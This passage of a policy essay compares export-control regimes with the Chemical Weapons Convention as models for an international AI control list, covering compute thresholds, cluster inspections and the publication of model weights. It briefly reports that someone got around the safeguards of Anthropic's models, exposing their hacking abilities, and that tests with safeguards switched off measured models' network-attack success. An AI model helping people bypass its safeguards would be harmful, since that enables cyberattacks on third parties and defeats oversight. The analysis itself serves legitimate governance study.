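The US government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015. Google replied that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the difficulty of complying with the new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned its draft. The United States then asked the other members to renegotiate the entry and included security researchers in its delegation.

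By December 2017 members had made three main changes:

- They replaced the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control".
- They exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- They exempted software that only delivers updates.

The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. EU states had applied the 2013 wording since the end of 2014 without any obvious collapse in security research, so some of the danger depended on how strictly officials would interpret it. But researchers can't plan their work on the hope that officials will be lenient. Members could have found the problem in 2013 by showing the draft to a few professional exploit writers.

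### What members still agree on

The United States could reopen the entry, but it needed every other member's consent to change it. Consensus has become harder to reach as the groups have grown. The NSG, for example, has gone from seven governments to 48. Requiring consensus does have a purpose, because a government that never accepted a control has little reason to enforce it.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia and the governments that arm Ukraine have had to agree on which military technology to restrict. The European Commission writes that the regimes made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *EU updates dual-use control list* that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list.

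This claim is too broad if it means all updates. In December 2022, Wassenaar members raised the limit on know-how for building computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced further changes. At the December 2025 plenary, members revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites.

Some of these changes required careful bargaining over figures. One laser entry used to cover certain single-mode industrial lasers above 1 kilowatt (kW). According to the National Law Review, the general limit is now 2 kW, but it is 1.5 kW for lasers with a spectral bandwidth of 40 to 100 gigahertz (GHz) and still 500 watts for those below 40 GHz. A 1.7 kW laser therefore needs an export licence if its bandwidth is 60 GHz, but not if it is 200 GHz.

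Many of the recent Wassenaar changes relax a control or clarify it. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, has meanwhile tightened its controls. It used to control machines that build DNA and RNA chains of more than 1,500 bases, and it now controls machines that build chains of more than 500.

The main items Wassenaar's members have not agreed to add are quantum computers, advanced AI chips and several kinds of chip-making equipment. Members don't publish their objections, so the evidence that Russia blocked these items comes mainly from Western governments and the press. Other members may also have had doubts, but many Western members have since adopted nearly identical entries, which suggests they had already agreed on the wording among themselves.

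Members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026. If they agree on changes and the EU adopts them at its usual pace, the changes will apply to European exporters in late 2027.

### Parallel controls on chips and quantum computers

Governments that wanted these controls began to adopt them nationally. Hogan Lovells names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden as EU states that did so. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and chip-making tools to its own list. It waived the licence requirement for countries that adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to join but no power to block the controls.

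Britain introduced its entry for AI-training chips in April 2024. The Export Control Joint Unit announced new parameters in March 2025, and these took effect on 20 May, according to its *NTE 2025/13* (2025). They became law 70 days after the announcement, a fifth of the time the EU needed to remove underwater cameras.

EU law made a common European version harder to adopt, because the Commission can amend the EU list only to match commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted additional commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as sufficient even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its list. A company that is refused a licence might challenge this interpretation in court.

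The new controls took effect on 15 November 2025 in a separate "500 series". Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) lists entries for quantum computers, extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, dry etching equipment and cryogenic cooling systems, among others. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that Britain deleted its national entries and adopted the EU's numbering from 16 December. For a month, the new EU entries applied in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU list directly, while the older British entries applied in the rest of the UK.

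South Korea followed in September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) describes about 80 additions and changes, including advanced chips and chip-making equipment, as updates adopted by the four regimes. But the EU treats its own chip entries as outside the regimes' decisions, so South Korea probably also adopted some of the parallel controls.

### Arguments about acting without consensus

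Supporters of the parallel controls argue that Russia shouldn't be able to decide which technology other countries sell, least of all while those countries have sanctions against it. Countries using parallel controls can also act sooner. The EU put its 2025 commitments into law in 176 days and its April 2026 commitments in 219 days, compared with 351 days for the underwater cameras. This comparison makes the parallel route look slightly faster than it is, because it leaves out the months of negotiation before the commitments.

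The Commission also argues that uniform EU controls are more effective and transparent than separate national ones and create a level playing field, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. Under the older arrangement, if only the Dutch list covers a machine, Belgium may require a licence for it but doesn't have to. National lists still exist, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

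Critics worry about fragmentation, because separate lists can differ in wording and coverage. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 on 850 square millimetres of silicon has a performance density of about 5.88. Exporting it to China requires a licence under US rules, which set the limit at a TPP of 4,800, but not under the EU's entry, which starts at 6,000 for chips with a density below 5.92. A European seller could therefore export it, unless it contains enough American technology for US rules to apply.

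Parallel controls also lack the reporting rules that come with the Wassenaar lists. If Germany blocks the sale of a quantum computer, Wassenaar's rules don't require it to tell Japan, since the computer isn't on the common list. The governments can tell each other anyway, but they need a new arrangement to do it reliably. Wassenaar members that didn't help draft the parallel entries, possibly including India and Türkiye, don't have to adopt them.

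An older precedent supports the critics. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes the Declaration of London of 1909, which sorted goods into absolute contraband, conditional contraband and a free list. States could move goods to a stricter list on their own, and during the First World War almost all trade became contraband. Today's suppliers have less reason to restrict so much trade, because their own companies lose the sales. But every government that adds items without consensus makes it easier for others to do the same, including for protectionist reasons.

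The EU still partly has the consensus problem. All its member states had to accept the commitments, so any one of them could have blocked the 2025 update, as Russia had blocked the Wassenaar update.

### How the chemical treaty added Novichok agents

Under the CWC, no single country can block a change to the schedules. A government sends its proposal to the head of the OPCW, who evaluates it within 60 days. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days after the proposal arrives. If the Council recommends the change, the change is final unless a party objects within another 90 days. If one does, the proposal goes to a conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. The change takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies the parties.

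If no one objects, this process takes about 360 days, roughly as long as the EU took with the underwater cameras. But the change then binds all 193 parties on the same day, whereas each supplier government adopts list changes separately.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The Soviet Union had developed these agents decades earlier, but no schedule listed them. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1. Russia made its own proposal and objected to theirs after the Executive Council recommended it.

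The objection sent the matter to the conference, where Russia could have lost a vote. The governments negotiated instead, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted by consensus both the original proposal and a revised version of Russia's. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

The possibility of a vote probably helped produce this agreement, though Russia also got some of what it wanted. But these were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997, so an easier procedure doesn't by itself lead to frequent updates. Updates were also less urgent than they would be for an export list, because the treaty already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

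### Revising an AI list

An AI list would need a faster procedure than any of these. Suppose experts set a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP because a dangerous capability needs that much training compute, and the requirement then falls 3-fold a year. After Britain's 70 days, the same capability would need about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the time a change that takes 351 days becomes law, it would need about 3.5 × 10^25, and after the 33 months between the NSG's decision and the IAEA's publication, about 4.9 × 10^24.

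Members could save time by agreeing in advance how far experts may change an existing threshold. For example, a technical group could meet every three months and adjust a threshold by up to a factor of two. The change would take effect in all member countries on the same date, 60 days later, unless a third of the members objected. Each country would have to write its law to refer to the current international threshold, and some parliaments would resist giving up control over that figure.

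Members should be more cautious when adding new kinds of item, as the intrusion software entry showed. Before adopting new wording, they should publish a draft and let chip designers, cloud companies and outside researchers test it on real products. For instance, a draft that covered "technology for developing" a dangerous model could also cover research to make models safer.

The United States would probably not accept a two-thirds vote on chips that its own companies design, and the Netherlands might not accept one on lithography machines. A more realistic rule would require a majority that includes the main suppliers of the item. These suppliers could stop a control on their own products, but they can already do that by refusing to enforce it. A member that sells none of the item could no longer block the others.

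Members also have to decide what happens when they can't agree. A frozen limit on chip speed gradually covers more ordinary products, so exporters press their governments to reach an agreement. Developers have no reason to complain about a frozen limit on training compute, because it gradually covers less of what it was meant to control. The compute limit should therefore fall on a fixed schedule unless members vote to stop it.

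## Which structures fit AI better than the chemical schedules

Several researchers have designed AI controls by combining older regimes. They take their trade rules mostly from the supplier groups and inspections from the IAEA or the CWC, but disagree widely about where to set the limits.

### What researchers have proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three bands for training runs:

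- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the run is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

DeepSeek's V3 model, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal under the draft, which also requires any cluster faster than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit follows from the training bands, much as the MTCR's component entries follow from its missile threshold. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

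The draft has presumptions like the MTCR's, but they depend on the buyer's country as well as the item. AI chip sales have a presumption of approval between parties and a presumption of denial to outsiders. Chip-making equipment has no presumption of approval even between parties, and both leading governments must consent to each transfer. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country could join the agreement, build factories with imported equipment and then leave.

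*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check how each country regulates its largest training runs, and members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. Belfield chose the nuclear precedent partly because AI chips have even fewer suppliers than nuclear dual-use items. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

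*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes ways for governments to pause AI development. It puts chip-making items into three tiers: core machines and design software, consumables such as photomasks and special gases, and packaging equipment. The tiers reflect an item's place in production and all require the same declarations and inspections, whereas the MTCR's categories set different levels of control. For finished chips, an international council would keep a control list modeled on Wassenaar's and cap how many each buyer could have. Governments would also set domestic production quotas, as the United States does for controlled drugs.

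Wassenaar is a weak model for the caps. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the arrangement has no formal inspection or enforcement powers and that its members apply export controls differently. Capping each buyer would require a reliable count of the chips that buyer already has.

### The letter to Anthropic

The US government has used a catch-all control on deployed models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities.

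Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

The letter took effect much faster than any list could have, but the government had published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. It also affected far more people than it was meant to stop. A list that stated in advance which models needed a licence, and for whom, would at least have given Anthropic time to build a way to check its users.

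### Five tests

The table compares the CWC schedules with five mechanisms from the supplier groups. The criteria are whether officials can measure the controlled item, whether the mechanism allows for civilian use, what happens as the appropriate limit changes, whether the mechanism still works when the item can be copied, and whether it covers domestic production.

| Structure | Measurement | Civilian use | Moving limit | Copying | Production at home |
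|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC schedules | Exact for chemicals; site quantities suit chips | Top tier assumes very little | Slow to change | Quantity caps fail | Yes |
| System threshold | Training compute is easy to estimate, capability is not | Ignores it | Must fall every year | Can cover copies, but hard to enforce | No |
| Derived components | Data sheets for chips | Can exempt most consumer products | Needs frequent review | Not a problem for chips | No |
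| Conditions of supply | Inspectors must check use | Allows it | An old limit does less harm | Works only with sealed machines | In importing states |
| Graded reporting | Totals in TPP | Hardly interferes | An old limit hides some sales | Fails | No |
| Catch-all control | Depends on intelligence | Allows it if officials know the use | No limit to update | Fails after publication | Not in the regimes' versions |

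Civilian use is the biggest problem for a three-schedule list, because the most capable AI models are also among the most widely used. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, so drafters who followed the CWC's criteria would have to put these models in Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules and covers widely used chemicals such as phosgene. Putting them in Schedule 1 anyway would outlaw most of the industry. The NSG's conditions of supply avoid this choice because they allow suppliers to sell a widely used item under inspection.

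The schedules also suit stable items. A chemist can identify sarin in a sample, and it will be just as poisonous in ten years, but a developer can fine-tune a listed AI model and release it under a new name a week later. An AI list therefore has to define models by thresholds, which go out of date. An outdated threshold does less harm under conditions of supply than under a presumption of denial, because the buyer of a product that no longer needs control can still get it, though they have to accept an unnecessary inspection.

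Most of the CWC's thresholds are yearly quantities at a plant. A similar limit on the total at one site would suit AI chips better than the MTCR's limits on single items. But a limit on quantity, such as the CWC's cap of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals per state, would not work for model weights, because a state with one copy of a model can make as many more as it has room to store.

The supplier groups' mechanisms depend on checks that nobody yet carries out reliably. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls on chips assume, but do not themselves provide, the ability to verify how buyers use the chips, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting chips or combining slower ones.

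### An illustrative AI list

The following list is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It combines the features that did best in the tests with the CWC's domestic declarations and inspections.

| Tier | Limit | Rule | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuned versions | Strong presumption of denial for transferring copies, with exceptions for the developer's own data centres and sealed machines | The limit halves every year unless members vote to stop it |
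| Chip-making equipment | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and equipment for making HBM | Case-by-case review; members consult whoever refused the same sale | A majority that includes the main suppliers |
| Large clusters | More than 50 million TPP at one site or linked sites, counting 16-bit speed | Declaration and inspection, at home and abroad; exports only to states that accept this for all their large clusters | Experts recalculate the limit when the one for weights changes |
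| Smaller chip orders | Data-centre chips of at least 4,800 TPP, if the buyer stays below the cluster limit | General licence for states that declare their clusters, case-by-case review for others; half-yearly totals in TPP | Experts, every three months, by up to a factor of two |
| Unlisted items | None | Licence if a government informs the seller of a suspected dangerous use | Each government, with notice to the others within a week |

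Experts would derive the cluster limit from the limit for weights. A cluster of 50 million TPP, or about 3,200 H100s, can perform roughly 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, which is a tenth of the weights limit. To do a 10^26 FLOP run in secret, a developer would therefore need about ten unlinked clusters just below the cluster limit, or one such cluster running for two and a half years.

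Inspectors could probably find most undeclared clusters of this size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The yearly halving cannot continue for long. A cluster at the limit needs about 1,250 Nvidia B300 chips today. After two years, the limit would be 12.5 million TPP, or about 310 B300s, which would fit in a few racks. Halving may also be too slow. At the 3-fold yearly rate used earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in three years, while the limit falls only 8-fold. Members would have to choose between missing some dangerous models and inspecting far more sites.

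### A university buys 1,000 chips

A university in Brazil orders 1,000 H100s for its science departments. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, well below the cluster limit, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would need about eight years for a 10^26 FLOP training run. If Brazil declares its large clusters, the seller can use the general licence. The seller checks that the university is the real buyer, and the seller's government adds the order to its half-yearly TPP total for Brazil.

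The yearly exemption in the US AI Diffusion Rule, equal to about 1,700 H100s, would have covered this order. Mobile World Live's *US toughens up rules on AI chip exports* reported that the exemption would probably help universities, research organisations and medical institutions. Under the November 2026 rule, the seller needs a licence because Brazil is one of the five countries the US government considers likely to divert chips. Scher and colleagues would be stricter than either rule, since 1,000 H100s is more than 60 times the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored.

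The illustrative list counts 16-bit speed so that fast 4-bit arithmetic doesn't inflate the total. A cluster of 1,000 B300s totals 40 million TPP at 16-bit speed, which is below the limit for a large cluster, but it would total 60 million at 4-bit speed and exceed the limit. The university would also exceed it if it linked its 1,000 H100s with those of three similar universities. If the limit halved twice, the university would have to declare chips it had owned for two years.

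A three-schedule list would probably allow this purchase as well. Because industry uses AI chips in bulk, they would belong in Schedule 3, where manufacturers declare what they make. The university would appear only in trade statistics. Brazil would need to certify the end use if it had not joined the agreement.

### A large cluster in Malaysia

A Malaysian company wants 35,000 B300 chips for a new data centre. At 16-bit speed, their combined total processing performance (TPP) is 1.4 billion, 28 times the cluster limit. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

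Under the illustrative list, suppliers refuse the company the chips unless Malaysia agrees to declare every cluster above the limit, including any built with Huawei chips, and to let inspectors in. The country may already be moving towards declarations. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

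The current American rule depends more on who owns the data centre. The Malaysian company needs a licence, but Katten explains that a buyer headquartered in the United States is exempt from the requirement for Malaysia if it reports monthly. Either owner's supplier would need a licence if the data centre provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That is about 200 B300s at their fastest speed, less than 1 per cent of the cluster. The illustrative list treats both owners alike, but relies on the catch-all control to stop a particular tenant.

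The inspectors would still need a way to see what the chips were doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adding secure hardware to chips so that owners can prove they are meeting licence conditions. Such hardware could reveal a long training run without exposing a customer's data. But it does not exist yet, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that it needs several years of research. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records, power measurements and visits.

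The outcome could be quite different under a three-schedule list. If Malaysia were outside the agreement, Schedule 3 rules would let suppliers sell it 35,000 chips, or 350,000, with an end-use certificate, while Schedule 2 rules would forbid any sale. Neither schedule would give Malaysia the option of buying a large cluster subject to inspection without joining the whole treaty.

### Publishing a model's weights

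The supplier groups normally exempt information in the public domain, so whoever writes an AI list has to decide whether publishing a model's weights counts as a transfer. If it doesn't, a developer in a member country that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could publish the weights for anyone to download, even if it may not send them to a foreign customer.

The illustrative list treats the first publication of weights from a model above the limit as a transfer to every country, so the presumption of denial applies. Officials could make an exception if equally capable weights were already public, since a refusal would achieve little. After publication, nobody would need a licence to pass the weights on. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could be published freely this year, but not next year, when the limit would fall to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

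Such a rule would hinder researchers, who use published weights to study how models work and to test safety methods, and companies, which use them to avoid depending on one supplier. American courts might also treat publication as protected speech. Members would therefore need published criteria for exceptions and a short deadline for decisions, neither of which Anthropic had in June 2026.

The rule would also not cover developers in countries outside the group. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in British and American government tests it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. A suppliers' list without China might keep the best weights private for a while,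 but models that can carry out some of the same attacks are already public.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They would instead ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train older models further. But under their assumptions, 16 H100s could do that much computation in about 73 days, and nobody would be monitoring a cluster of that size.

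If the model were in Schedule 1 of a three-schedule list, nobody could publish it or sell access to it for ordinary business. If it were in Schedule 3, the developer could publish it after declaring it. The illustrative list lets the developer sell access but not hand out copies.

### Objections to a suppliers' list

Supplier groups don't restrict their own members' programmes, and the illustrative list only partly fills this gap. Members have to declare their large clusters and open them to inspection, but they may still train any model there. Stopping a training run would require a limit on training itself, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, which both the American and Chinese governments would have to accept. Defenders of supplier groups can reply that a few governments could start controlling trade now. Nuclear inspections developed slowly even after governments had agreed in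 principle. Belfield notes that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding.

Excluded states may see the suppliers as a cartel. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access, and critics have long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair for similar reasons. Friendly countries have complaints too. After the June 2026 letter, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Holland & Knight says that under the November 2026 rule, chip designers based in Israel cannot become "authorized", so those without another form of approval face immediate disruption at the factories that make their chips.

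Belfield replies that a conditional agreement is fairer than the present controls, because any country can qualify by meeting the conditions. This is a good argument if suppliers apply the conditions evenly, but India's exemption from the NSG's rules suggests that suppliers will relax them for important customers. Letting buyer countries help write the inspection rules would give them some protection, but it would also make the rules slower to change.

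Controls may also speed up rival production. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although many European countries were American allies. They also cite encryption software, which spread through academic papers and open-source code despite American export restrictions, which were largely dismantled in 2000.

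Belfield answers that the existing chip controls already create this incentive, and that most assessments put a fully Chinese supply chain years, if not decades, away. He wrote this in 2024, and Huawei's reported output of 750,000 AI chips in 2026 makes the longer estimates less convincing. Supplying chips with conditions should provoke less rival production than refusing to supply them, because a buyer that can get chips has less reason to make them. But China held up purchases of H200s that the United States had approved, so it evidently wants its own industry even when imports are available. No one can say with confidence how much the controls have sped up that industry's growth.

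A list that depends on there being few suppliers could also fail when there are many. The NSG's experience is fairly encouraging. It controls goods with dozens of manufacturers, partly because new suppliers joined, including China in 2004. The MTCR did worse with drones, where China was a major seller but not a member. An AI group should therefore try to admit new suppliers before they start exporting in quantity. China is the obvious candidate, but it is also the country that most of today's chip controls are meant to restrict. A group that included China would have to give up some of those controls or offer China a way to satisfy them.

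### The case for the chemical treaty

The CWC's supporters can argue that these objections are much weaker against a treaty with the same obligations for every member. No party may keep chemical weapons while forbidding them to others, and inspectors visit American plants as well as Indian ones. A country is more likely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres if the inspecting countries accept them too.

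The treaty's challenge inspections can also cover secret sites, and Scher and colleagues modelled part of their draft on these inspections. A supplier group can refuse to sell more chips to a country it suspects, but it has no right to inspect buildings there.

The CWC bans chemical weapons even if its schedules don't list them. An AI treaty could similarly ban training a model for mass killing, however much compute the training used. That would cover a deliberate weapons project even if the treaty's compute threshold was years out of date. But it wouldn't cover a developer that trained a general model for ordinary customers and then discovered that it could design a pathogen. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident, so a ban based on purpose would not be enough for them.

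Schedule 1 could become useful for general models if governments decided that the most capable ones should exist only for research. Each country might then have one approved facility for training them, like the single small-scale facility for nerve agents. Belfield suggests a related approach in which the United States and its allies would run a joint project to concentrate the largest training runs at a few highly secure sites.

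Governments are far from that decision now, because they want the economic and military benefits of these models. They might agree sooner on narrower items, such as a model trained specifically to design new nerve agents. Such a model would fit Schedule 1 well. It has almost no civilian use, and a defence laboratory that wanted one to test gas masks could ask for the same kind of permission it needs for the agents themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study arms control for military AI already draw on the CWC and on treaties covering missiles and biological weapons.
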